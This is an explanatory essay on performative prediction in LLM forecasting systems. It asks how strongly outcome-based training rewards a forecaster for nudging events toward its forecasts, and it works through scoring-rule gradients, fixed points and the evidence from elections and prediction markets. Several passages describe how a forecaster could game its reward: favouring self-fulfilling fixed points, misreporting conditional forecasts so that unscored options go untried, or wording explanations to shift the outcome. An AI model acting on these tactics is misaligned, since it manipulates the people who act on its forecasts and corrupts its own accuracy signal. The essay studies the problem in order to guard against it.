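# When a forecast barely moves its outcome: how strong is the training signal to influence events?

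## How a forecast's influence can enter its training

Forecasting systems built on large language models estimate the probability of future events, such as a central bank cutting its interest rate in March. Developers train these systems by scoring each probability against what happened and using the score to adjust the model. Over thousands of questions, the probabilities tend to become more accurate.

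Some forecasts also change the events they describe. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would prompt economic activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this idea from Morgenstern into machine learning, where researchers call it performativity, and gives two everyday examples. In the first, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and shows it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A forecast that makes the predicted event more likely in this way is *self-fulfilling*. In the second, a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. This forecast is *self-defeating*, meaning that it makes the predicted event less likely.

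If people act on a system's published forecasts, and the outcomes are used to score the system in training, training could in principle reward it for nudging events toward what it forecast. Whether this matters in practice depends on the size of the effect. One forecast usually moves an event very little, and any single outcome is mostly chance. Nobody appears to have measured the whole chain, from published forecast to changed event to changed model. In their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) accept that published forecasts can influence outcomes in markets, but conclude that existing evaluations do not yet establish the effect. Much of the answer therefore has to be calculated from stated assumptions, with some of the inputs taken from published findings.

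### From a question to an update

In the interest-rate example, a developer gives the model the question, usually with some news articles, and the model writes out reasoning that ends in a probability, here 0.8. The bank decides in March. Forecasters call this the question's *resolution*, the moment its real-world answer is known. The developer records the outcome as 1 if the bank cuts rates and 0 if it does not, then uses it to score the forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a typical reward, the negative of the squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is the negative of the Brier score. A forecast of 0.8 gets a reward of −0.04 if the bank cuts and −0.64 if it does not.

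Squaring the gap gives the true probability the lowest expected loss. If the true probability is 0.8, a report of 0.8 loses 0.16 on average, while reports of 0.7 and 0.9 each lose 0.17. If the developer scored by the plain gap instead, a report of 0.8 would lose 0.32 on average and a report of 1.0 only 0.20, so training would teach exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* is a scoring formula under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score, as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score is also the negative of the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model to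 predict text.

The proviso about affecting the outcome matters because an honest forecaster loses less on average when an event is closer to certain. The average loss is 0.25 on a coin flip, 0.16 on an event with a probability of 0.8 and 0.09 on one with a probability of 0.9. Forecasters who can influence events can therefore lower their average loss by moving those events toward certainty. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in this situation the best-scoring forecast generally differs from the honest one.

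Developers improve a model using a *gradient*, the slope of its score, which is how fast the score rises or falls as they adjust something slightly. A real model has billions of adjustable internal numbers, but the forecast itself can serve as a simple example. At a forecast of 0.8, the Brier reward rises by 0.4 per unit of forecast if the event happens and falls by 1.6 per unit if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is 0.8, these slopes average to zero, so an honest forecast stays where it is. If the true probability were 0.85, they would average to 0.10, which would move the forecast up. This average slope is the *accuracy term*, the part of the training gradient that moves the forecast toward the event's actual probability.

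Language models complicate this because they write a long text before giving a probability, often with web searches in it, and nobody can calculate a slope through a web search. Developers mostly avoid the problem by using *reinforcement learning* on sampled answers. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the developer scores each answer and makes the text that led to the better-scoring ones more likely in future. Suppose the model answers 0.7 once and 0.9 once. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so the update favours the text that led to 0.9. If the event doesn't happen, the update favours the text that led to 0.7.

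But both rewards are negative, so an update on raw rewards would make both answers less likely, by different amounts. Developers therefore subtract a *baseline*, a reference score that reduces the noise. The simplest baseline is the group's average reward, here −0.05, which leaves the 0.9 answer at +0.04 and the 0.7 answer at −0.04. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group average doesn't change the direction of the average update. The proof assumes that the sampled forecasts are independent of the outcome, and a forecast that influences its outcome violates that assumption.

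### Can the forecast reach the outcome?

Whether influence can enter any of this depends on what happens between the answer and the resolution.

Developers commonly train models on questions that have already been resolved, so that they don't have to wait weeks for a result. A model's knowledge stops at some date, so it doesn't know the answer to a question about the following month, even when the developer does. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 such questions, all from after the model's knowledge ended. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) likewise hide later information from the model and score its forecasts against what happened. The training set in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes 2,000 resolved questions from the forecasting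 site Metaculus alongside some 50,000 others.

A model's answer cannot influence a question that has already resolved: if the bank voted last year, nothing the model says today will change the vote. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Treutlein and Hudson, who helped write the scoring-rule paper, conclude that a model trained on historical data may never learn to steer outcomes through its predictions. Steering brings no advantage on data the model cannot affect. An older public forecast, perhaps from an earlier version of the same system, may have influenced the outcome, but the answer the developer is now scoring did not.

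Live forecasts also have almost no influence on outcomes if nobody acts on them. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to collect 500 questions every evening, all due to resolve the next day. The model gives four answers to each question, and the system stores them. The following evening, the system fetches the outcomes, computes Brier rewards and updates the model. The events are still open when the model answers, so the forecasts could influence them, but the paper says only that the forecasts are stored and doesn't mention anyone reading them.

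Some researchers want this separation. A commenter on *predictors as agents*, another Alignment Forum post, summarises a remedy by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, which is to keep predictions hidden during training so that self-fulfilling prophecies get no reward. The commenter adds that a system trained this way does not account for the effect its forecasts will have once they are public, and that for something like stock prices this leaves an error that no amount of training removes.

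In live forecasting, a *published forecast* is one that people or other systems see and can act on before the resolution. When some of them act on it, the event's probability shifts, and the outcome is then used in training. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a medical example in which risk predictors influence what doctors and patients do, which affects health outcomes, and developers then refit their models to the changed data and redeploy them. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) identifies the same loop in language-model systems that keep updating themselves, since each update can change the training data for the next.

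Only this last arrangement can carry a training signal for influence, and even here publishing the forecast is not enough to create one. One sample question in FutureWorld asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day will fall between 84 and 85°F. Publishing a forecast would not change that temperature, however many people read it. How far a forecast can move its event depends on both the question and the audience, and needs to be quantified.

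That number is the *influence slope*, written b, which is the change in the event's probability per unit change in the published forecast. Forecasts are self-fulfilling when b is positive and self-defeating when it is negative. Oesterheld and colleagues give a deliberately strong example, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula they chose for the readers' reaction gives a slope of about 0.93 at a forecast of 0.8, so raising the forecast slightly from there raises the actual probability by nearly as much.

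Their bank example also has three forecasts that come true as stated: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the published forecast gives a 10% chance of a run, for instance, the chance becomes 10%. Each of these is a *fixed point*, a forecast that equals the event's probability once the forecast has been published. When forecasts influence events, an honest forecast is naturally understood as a fixed point, so there can be more than one honest forecast of the same event.

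### The running example

Most real forecasts have far less influence than that newspaper. The example used from here on has three hypothetical numbers.

The system publishes a forecast of p = 0.8 for the event. With that forecast public, the event's probability is in fact 80%, so the forecast is a fixed point.

With an influence slope of b = 0.01, publishing a forecast of 90% instead of 80% raises the event's probability from 80% to 80.1%. Doing this for a thousand separate events of this kind would cause, on average, one extra occurrence that no one could identify.

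The *forecast spread*, s = 0.1, is the standard deviation of the forecasts the model gives when the developer samples it repeatedly on the same question. If the forecasts follow a bell curve around 0.8, about two thirds of them fall between 0.7 and 0.9. The spread matters because reinforcement learning works by comparing answers. If the model gave exactly 0.8 every time, there would be no higher forecasts for training to reinforce, even though they would do slightly better. With a spread of 0.1, the typical variation in the forecast moves the event's probability by 0.001.

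### Fitting the outcome or rewarding the answer

Even when live forecasts are published, their influence on outcomes becomes a training signal only if the model is updated by reinforcement learning on sampled answers rather than by supervised fitting.

In supervised fitting, the developer takes the outcome as given and calculates how the score on that outcome would have changed with a different forecast. This calculation ignores the possibility that a different forecast might have led to a different outcome. Sampled-answer training uses a cruder measure, the score the answer actually received, which includes any effect the answer had by changing the event. Treutlein and Hudson make this point about their own setting. A model that learns by differentiating the score on the observed outcome tends toward fixed points. Policy gradients, the usual technical name for sampled-answer updates, would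 instead favour whichever forecast scores best with its influence included.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, make the same distinction by writing the full gradient as a sum of two parts. One part is for how the loss changes on fixed data, and the other is for how the data respond to the model. Ordinary repeated gradient descent estimates only the fixed-data part. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) similarly notes that repeated retraining essentially ignores the part that anticipates the model's own effects. For a forecaster, the fixed-data part is the accuracy term. The other part is the *influence term*, or influence gradient, which rewards the forecast for changing the event's probability.

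Supervised fitting and sampled rewards give different results in the running example. The figures here are a calculation, not a published result, and assume that the system publishes 0.7 on half of a large set of identical questions and 0.9 on the other half, with a separate outcome for each question. The event's probability is then 0.799 after the low forecast and 0.801 after the high one. Supervised fitting pulls the low forecasts up by 0.198 on average and the high ones down by the same amount, so the pulls cancel and nothing favours going higher. Under sampled rewards, the average loss is 0.1692 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.1704 for a forecast of 0.7. Without influence, both losses would be exactly 0.17. The high forecast's 0.0012 advantage exists only because publishing 0.9 makes the event slightly more likely than publishing 0.7 does.

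A model trained by supervised fitting on outcomes that its forecasts have shifted will correctly learn the shifted probabilities, but the training does not favour forecasts that make the event easier to predict. In many settings, this difference from reward-based training does not show. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that with known labels, direct fitting reaches the same optimum as a sampled-reward gradient, with less variance. This equivalence holds only if the labels do not depend on the model's answers. Treutlein and Hudson warn that even with supervised fitting, a search over training settings can bring back a reward for making events easier to predict, if developers choose the settings with the best accumulated score on events that the forecasts could affect.

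Sampled-answer training can, but doesn't have to, contain an influence term. The calculation above gave every answer its own outcome. If a developer instead publishes one forecast and scores several sampled answers against the single outcome that followed, most of those answers had no effect on the outcome, and how much of the lead remains depends on the details of the algorithm.

The reward also depends on luck. A published forecast of 0.9 loses 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so its reward varies from case to case with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The average lead of 0.0012 is the *signal*, and this variation is the *noise*. Before any baseline is subtracted, the noise is more than two hundred times larger than the signal. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the average size of the influence term divided by the random scatter of its estimate.

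Noise alone does not prevent learning. The blog post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* compares this to ordinary language-model training, where an excellent prediction of the next word is sometimes penalized because the writer made a typo. Over enough updates, such accidents average out. But the accuracy term on a badly wrong forecast is large, while the influence term in the running example is very small, and averaging helps only when outcomes are at least partly independent. The outcomes of a hundred questions about one election depend largely on the same chance events. Their *effective number of resolutions*, the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information, may be closer to five than to a hundred. Averaging also doesn't help when the push changes direction from question to question. The strength of the training signal therefore depends on whether the push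 is distinguishable from chance in the training data and whether it points the same way often enough to change the model.

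## The size and direction of the push from one forecast

In the running example, published forecasts of 0.9 scored 0.0012 higher on average than published forecasts of 0.7. Dividing that lead by the 0.2 gap between the forecasts gives the influence term for this example, 0.006 per unit of forecast. Calculus gives the term for any forecast, slope and scoring rule, and an upper bound on how far the term can move a forecast from the truth.

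### Splitting the gradient

Let q be the event's probability once the forecast p is public. The forecaster gets one reward if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so the expected reward is

q × (reward if it happens) + (1 − q) × (reward if it doesn't).

A slightly higher forecast changes both rewards, since each depends on p. It also changes q, by b per unit of forecast, and this moves weight from one reward to the other. By the product rule, the slope of the expected reward is the accuracy term,

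q × (slope of the reward if it happens) + (1 − q) × (slope of the reward if it doesn't),

plus the influence term,

b × (reward if it happens − reward if it doesn't).

Under the Brier score the two rewards are −(1 − p)² and −p², and their slopes are 2(1 − p) and −2p. Weighting the slopes by q and 1 − q gives 2(q − p), and the difference between the rewards simplifies to 2p − 1. The whole gradient is therefore

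2(q − p) + b(2p − 1).

In the running example q and p are both 0.8, so the accuracy term is zero. The rewards differ by 0.6, and multiplying that by the slope of 0.01 gives 0.006, as before.

Under the logarithmic score the rewards are log p and log(1 − p), and the same steps give

(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) + b log(p/(1 − p)).

The influence term is now b times the log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. At a probability of 0.8, the log odds are 1.39, so the push is about 0.014.

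The difference between the two rewards works like a stake in a bet. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2022) compares the forecaster to a trader who has bought securities that pay out if a candidate wins. The trader gains from anything that helps the candidate, and may buy a few more securities at a small loss if the purchase raises the candidate's chances. A forecaster who has published 80% is in the same position, because its reward is 0.6 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't.

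At 50% the stake is zero, because the reward is the same whether or not the event happens, so there is no push, however large the slope. Above 50% the forecaster gains if the event happens, and below 50% if it doesn't. The push on a self-fulfilling forecast is therefore away from 50%. The push on a self-defeating forecast has the opposite sign, so it is toward 50%. With b = −0.01, for example, the push at 80% is −0.006, because publishing a slightly lower number makes the event slightly more likely. In both cases, moving the forecast in the direction of the push makes the outcome more certain.

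Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier loss into (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the event's probability. The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the event's own uncertainty, which a forecaster can reduce only by influencing the event.

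### How far the best forecast moves

The push doesn't move a forecast far when the slope is small. When the forecast moves away from the event's true probability, the accuracy term pulls it back, and the pull grows with the error. In the running example, an error of 0.003 produces a pull of 0.006, which is enough to cancel the push.

A more exact answer requires assuming how the event responds to forecasts other than 0.8. The simplest assumption is a straight line, with a slope of 0.01 everywhere. The forecast with the highest expected Brier reward is then 80.31%, about 0.3 percentage points above the honest one. Publishing it raises the event's probability by about 0.003 percentage points, or roughly 30 extra occurrences in a million such events. The table gives the same calculation for other honest forecasts, with the same slope.

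| Honest forecast | Push, Brier | Best forecast, Brier | Push, logarithmic | Best forecast, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50.00% | 0 | 50.00% |
| 60% | 0.0020 | 60.10% | 0.0041 | 60.10% |
| 80% | 0.0060 | 80.31% | 0.0139 | 80.22% |
| 95% | 0.0090 | 95.46% | 0.0294 | 95.14% |
| 99% | 0.0098 | 99.50% | 0.0460 | 99.04% |

A larger push can move the forecast less. At 99%, the logarithmic push is nearly five times the Brier push, but it moves the forecast less than a tenth as far, because the logarithmic penalty for error also gets much steeper near certainty. Under the Brier score, whenever the honest forecast is above about 99.5%, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 100%.

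Moving the forecast from 80% to 80.31% lowers the expected Brier loss from 0.16 by only about 0.000009. This is far less than the lead of 0.0012 because that lead compares two forecasts that are both 10 points off, while this gain is measured against the honest forecast. The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the slope, since a smaller slope both weakens the push and brings the best-scoring forecast closer to the honest one. With a slope of 0.1, ten times as large, the best-scoring forecast would be 83.75% and the gain about 0.0011, over a hundred times as much.

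Under these assumptions, a small slope limits the distortion regardless of how the model learns. Even a forecaster that knew its influence perfectly and cared only about its score would stop at 80.31%.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) derives a formula for the best Brier forecast that gives the same 80.31%. Chan's model also includes audits, which fine the forecaster in proportion to the square of the misreport. Even with audits, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast the best one, except at 50%. The squared fine is almost zero for a tiny misreport, so the push always outweighs the fine close to the honest forecast. Larger fines move the best forecast closer to the honest one but never make the two equal. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

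Chan also models a self-defeating case, in which confident forecasts move the event's probability toward 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay home on election day. The best-scoring forecasts in this case are less extreme than the original probability, meaning the probability if no forecast were published. Chan counts any departure from the original probability as misreporting, which overstates the manipulation. For example, if the original probability is 80%, then under Chan's formula with no fines, publishing 80% lowers the probability to about 69%. A forecast of about 73% would match the probability that results from publishing it, and the best-scoring forecast is about 68%. More than half of the drop from 80% to 68% therefore comes from the forecaster correctly tracking the event, and only the last five points come from the influence term.

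### A general ceiling

The balance between push and pull also limits the error under other scoring rules. The push and pull cancel at the best-scoring forecast, unless that forecast is 0 or 100%. When they cancel, the error is the slope times the stake, divided by how fast the stake grows as the forecast rises. Under the Brier score, the stake is 2p − 1 and grows at a rate of 2, so the error is b(2p − 1)/2 and never more than half the slope. Under the logarithmic score, Treutlein and Hudson calculate a maximum error of about 0.22 times the slope, reached near forecasts of 20% and 80%. For a slope of 0.01, the maximum error is 0.5 percentage points under the Brier score and about 0.22 under the logarithmic score.

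Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for any number of outcomes. They measure error as the straight-line distance between the full list of forecast probabilities and the list of actual ones. For the quadratic score, which is equivalent to Brier, the error is at most the largest slope times √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of outcomes. With two outcomes, the bound is 0.71 times the largest slope. This is the same bound as before, because an error of one point in one probability is also an error of one point in the other.

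They also checked numerically how close the best-scoring forecasts come to the ceiling. For yes-or-no questions with a straight-line response, some forecasts reach it at every slope up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, if the honest forecast is just above 50%, the forecast with the best Brier score is 100%, even though the event then has a probability of only about 75%. Beyond 0.5 the maximum error falls again, because even an extreme forecast pulls the event's probability close to itself.

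Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible outcomes to see typical errors as well as worst cases. In each world, a randomly drawn linear rule turned the forecast into the actual probabilities. They drew 1,000 worlds and dropped 52 that took their software more than two minutes to solve. In the remaining 948, the average error of the best-scoring forecast was 0.100, about what a forecaster would get by overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of these worlds, the error was above 0.138.

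Those errors are large because the simulated worlds responded strongly to the forecasts. The trend line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, more than fifty times the slope in the running example. Their average error is therefore a poor guide to forecasts that barely move their outcomes. The errors did fit the small-slope calculation in that they grew as the honest forecast moved away from equal odds on all five outcomes. This distance predicted the errors somewhat better than the strength of the influence did.

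### Changing the scoring rule

If the ceiling depends on the stake divided by its growth rate, a developer could lower it by choosing a scoring rule in which that ratio is small. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose stake grows exponentially with the forecast p, as e^(Kp). Its growth rate is always K times the stake, so the error is at most b/K, and the developer can make it as small as they like by increasing K.

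But the rule penalizes errors much more heavily at some forecasts than at others. With a slope of 0.01, cutting the ceiling to 0.1 points takes K = 10, and a given small error is then penalized about 3,000 times as heavily at a forecast of 90% as at 10%. Cutting it to 0.05 points takes K = 20 and raises that ratio to about nine million. A model trained this way would have almost no reason to get its low forecasts right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight ceiling has this kind of imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the ceiling comes down. The direction of the push changes too. The exponential rule scores the forecaster higher if the event happens, whatever the forecast, so the push on a self-fulfilling forecast is upward even below 50%.

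With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every world with a given amount of influence. The possible forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle. The expected score of an honest forecast can be drawn as a height above each point, with contour lines joining forecasts that would score equally well. If a sideways step along a contour shifts the actual probabilities uphill, to where outcomes are easier to predict, the forecaster can gain by misreporting. The misreport lowers the expected score only slightly, because a short stretch of contour is nearly straight, and the uphill shift raises it by more. A steeper scoring rule increases the loss and the gain together. With only two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so there is no sideways direction to exploit.

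This impossibility is less worrying when a forecast has only weak influence. The unavoidable error in the proof is only about 0.013 times the slope when the slope is small, and it occurs in a world constructed to produce it. For most purposes, the ordinary upper bound for the Brier or logarithmic score is already low, and replacing the scoring rule would cause more trouble than it prevents.

### When a small slope is no guarantee

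The ceiling assumes that the slope is small at every forecast the system might publish. Knowing the slope near the current forecast isn't enough.

At the three fixed points of Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example (10%, 60% and 90%), the expected Brier loss is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Moving from the middle point to either of the others reduces the loss by 0.15, more than ten thousand times the gain in the running example, and the forecast is still honest after the move. Treutlein and Hudson prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point between two others scores worse than at least one of them. In this example, the Brier score gives no incentive to choose the forecast that makes a run unlikely over the one that makes it likely, though the difference would matter to the bank's customers.

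If the slope is small everywhere, there cannot be more than one fixed point. Between one fixed point and the next, the event's probability rises by exactly as much as the forecast, so the average slope between them is 1. A developer who measured a slope of 0.01 around one fixed point could still miss a steep stretch further away.

A steep response can also pull the best-scoring forecast far from the only fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which the only fixed point, and so the only honest forecast, is 80%, and the slope below it is 0.97. Publishing a forecast of 0% lowers the event's probability to 2.4%. The expected Brier loss is then 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast, so the best-scoring forecast is near zero. That forecast is almost accurate, but publishing it makes the event unlikely, when it would have had an 80% chance under the honest forecast.

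Jumps cause a different problem, because the slope can be zero on both sides of a jump. Boeken and colleagues describe health officials who impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents the outbreak and its absence always allows one, so no forecast can match the resulting chance of an outbreak. The forecast with the best Brier score is exactly 50%, which leads the officials to do nothing and makes an outbreak certain.

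Even a tiny jump in the event's probability can matter if the forecaster can locate it. Suppose the event in the running example has a probability of 80% after any forecast below 81%, and 80.2% after any forecast of 81% or more. The average slope between forecasts of 70% and 90% is still 0.01. But publishing 81% instead of 80% lowers the expected loss by about 0.0011, more than a hundred times the best possible gain from the smooth response. A language model that scatters its forecasts widely would have trouble exploiting this. With a forecast spread of 0.1, the jump averages out to a push of about 0.005 on the model's average forecast, close to the smooth case. The risk of exploitation grows if training narrows the spread around the threshold or the model learns to recognise thresholds from the question.

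### Choices that cost no accuracy

So far the accuracy term has always opposed the influence term, because the forecaster could only move the event by changing a number that would later be scored. Some choices can move the event without changing that number, so the accuracy term doesn't oppose them.

Boeken and colleagues give an example with conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each of several decisions. A decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The first option actually succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the forecasts are honest, the decision-maker picks the first option and the forecaster's average Brier reward is −0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first option a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the average reward rises to about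 −0.19. The false forecast is never scored because nobody tries the first option.

The wording of a published explanation is a more ordinary case. A forecaster could publish 80% with a paragraph that encourages readers to act or one that discourages them. If one version raises the event's probability to 80.1%, the forecaster can report the new probability without distortion, and its expected Brier loss falls by about 0.0006. That is about 65 times the most it could gain by distorting the number. The gain per unit of added probability is 2q − 1, or 0.6 in this example. Nothing in the scoring rule opposes this push, so it continues until better wording has no further effect or some other part of training penalises the style.

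Experiments suggest that wording can change decisions even when the probability stays the same. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews one in which people advised a patient on a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it after reading that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did after reading that this was "quite uncertain". Readers took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30 to 35%. Of those who saw only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

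*Verbal Descriptions Accompanying Numeric Information About the Risk* (Olchowska-Kotala, 2019) tested words added to a number rather than substituted for it as in that experiment, which is closer to a forecast with an explanation. In one of its studies, 224 adults aged 40 to 90 read a conversation about a colonoscopy with a 1 in 1,000 risk of perforation, then rated on a five-point scale whether the patient would go ahead. The average was 3.41 among those who read that the risk was "low" or "not high", and 2.45 among those who read that it was "high" or "not low". In an earlier study, students read about a heart examination. Their average was 3.78 with the reassuring descriptions, 3.12 with the others, and 3.43 with the number alone.

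Both experiments collected answers about imaginary patients, and neither followed a forecast to its resolution, so they don't give a slope for wording. But they suggest that the slope for the number may not capture all of a forecast's influence. This matters only if the developer publishes the explanation and readers act on it.

Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that would cover wording as well as numbers: score only the forecast's error and remove the event's own uncertainty from the reward. Making an event more certain would then not increase the reward. They prove that some change of this kind is necessary, because no ordinary scoring rule, except one that gives the same score whatever happens, can ensure correct forecasts across all the kinds of influence they consider. But the scorer has to estimate the uncertainty from outcomes, and their estimator for the Brier score needs at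 least two outcomes under the same forecast and conditions. A central bank, for example, makes its March decision only once. A developer could pool outcomes from similar questions, but would have to assume that the events had the same probability.

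## How much published forecasts move real events

The influence slope of 0.01 in the running example was hypothetical. Real values are hard to find because researchers rarely change a published forecast at random and measure the outcome. Most experiments cover only some links in the causal chain from forecast to event. A forecast has to reach people who can affect the event and change their expectations and then their actions, and those actions have to change the outcome. The slope is roughly the product of the strengths of these links, so one very weak link keeps it close to zero.

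### Elections

Few forecasts reach as many people as those for a US presidential election. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, counted about 16 mentions of election probabilities a day on cable news in the last three months of the 2016 campaign. The day before the vote, forecasting websites had about half as much traffic as the *New York Times* site.

Westwood and colleagues tested how people interpret election forecasts by showing 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some read that a candidate who shared their views had an 87% chance of winning. On average, they put the candidate's chance at 70%, but expected a landslide, with 64.6% of the vote. Others were given the equivalent projection as a 55% vote share, and expected 56.5%.

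A second experiment tested whether probabilities change behaviour. Westwood and colleagues recruited 1,171 people for a five-round game. In each round, players joined one of two teams and saw a randomly chosen probability that their team would win. They could then pay $1 to vote for their team or abstain. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Players voted less often when the odds were further from even. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the probability was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away.

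These figures give a slope of about −0.17 in turnout per unit of distance from even odds, but no slope for who wins. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that players responded differently when their team was ahead than when it was behind. If both candidates in a real election lost the same proportion of their supporters, the result would not change. The game also could not measure whether voters switch to the likely winner, because players could not change teams.

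A forecast could affect the two candidates' turnout unequally if more of one candidate's supporters see it. Every site with a probabilistic forecast that Westwood and colleagues examined had a left-leaning audience on social media. If mostly one candidate's supporters see a forecast, a higher number for either candidate keeps some of them at home. This makes the forecast self-defeating when their own candidate is ahead and self-fulfilling when the opponent is ahead.

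A rough calculation from the game's numbers, not a published result, suggests how large the slope could be. In the Senate survey, a vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. With that much uncertainty, a candidate with an 80% chance has an expected vote share of about 53.7%, and each further point of vote share adds about 6 points to the chance of winning. Suppose turnout is 60% and publishing 90% instead of 80% lowers turnout by 1.7 points, as in the game, but only among the leader's supporters. The leader then loses about 0.7 points of vote share and between 4 and 5 points of win probability. Since the published forecast rose by 10 points, the slope is nearly −0.5.

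Real voters probably respond much less than players in a game. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay about CNN's partnership with the prediction market Kalshi, reviews the field evidence. (Its author consults for a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi.) After a Massachusetts legislative race ended in a tie, Enos and Fowler told some randomly chosen voters before the rerun that a single vote had decided the previous election, which barely changed turnout. Gerber and colleagues showed voters different poll results, which changed their beliefs about how close the race was but hardly changed turnout. In Swiss referendums, heavily publicised close polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points.

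The largest effect that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the mainland's exit polls were published. But an exit poll leaves little doubt about who won, unlike an ordinary forecast.

But small effects on turnout do not guarantee a small slope. Under the same assumptions as before, a slope of −0.01 only requires that raising the forecast by 10 points reduces turnout among the leader's supporters by 0.04 points more than among the opponent's. None of these experiments could detect a difference that small. The calculation assumes that every voter sees the forecast and nothing contradicts it. One more forecast among a dozen similar ones would add little to what voters already believe, so its slope should be much smaller.

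Forecasts might also affect an election by influencing a few powerful readers. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration's confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to its muted response to Russian interference in 2016. They also cite the FBI director James Comey, who said he had been certain Clinton would win when he told Congress he was reopening the investigation into her emails. Nobody knows how much of that confidence came from published probabilities, and an experiment on ordinary voters could not measure this effect.

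### Prices on prediction markets

Market prices can respond to a forecast within minutes. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the live forecast at the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House because it handled partial vote counts incorrectly. Westwood and colleagues note that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50% at about the same time, and that US government bond yields jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Some traders may have been reacting to the partial counts, so it is unclear how much of the movement the forecast caused.

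Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided that problem by moving prices at random. They used Manifold, a site where people bet on events in the site's own currency, which users could convert into donations to charity. They studied 817 markets on subjects such as elections, wars and AI. They placed bets to raise the price by 5 percentage points in some and lower it by 5 in others, and placed no bets in the rest.

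The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days (95% confidence interval about 3 to 8). Dividing by the 10 points gives slopes of 0.75, 0.69 and 0.56.

These slopes measure the effect on a later price, not on the event. A bet on whether a central bank will cut rates can move the market price for months without anyone at the bank noticing. The experiment contains a little evidence about events, because 46 of the markets had resolved by day 60. In those, the final price was 8.6 points higher in the raised group than in the lowered group, with a standard error of 18.3 points. This difference corresponds to an influence slope of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 4.4. The interval contains every realistic value, including zero, and even with several hundred resolved markets it would be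 far too wide to detect a slope of 0.01.

The price slopes could still matter in training if a developer scored forecasts against a later market price to avoid waiting for the event. If traders copied a system's published forecasts, those forecasts would help set the price used to score them. Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets rather than publishing forecasts, so their slopes would be only a loose guide to that case.

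A price change can last even if traders don't believe the new price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices went only about 40% of the way back when traders learned nothing from them, because each trader had limited money to bet against the change. When simulated traders fully adopted the market price as their own belief, the price did not go back at all.

Other sources of information seem to weaken the effect. Where Metaculus had the same question, 47% of the price change disappeared within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, though this difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.096). More of the change also disappeared within a week in markets with at least the median number of traders (33%) than in those with fewer (17%). In a smaller follow-up on 110 markets with a currency that users could redeem for dollars, prices again recovered only partly over six days.

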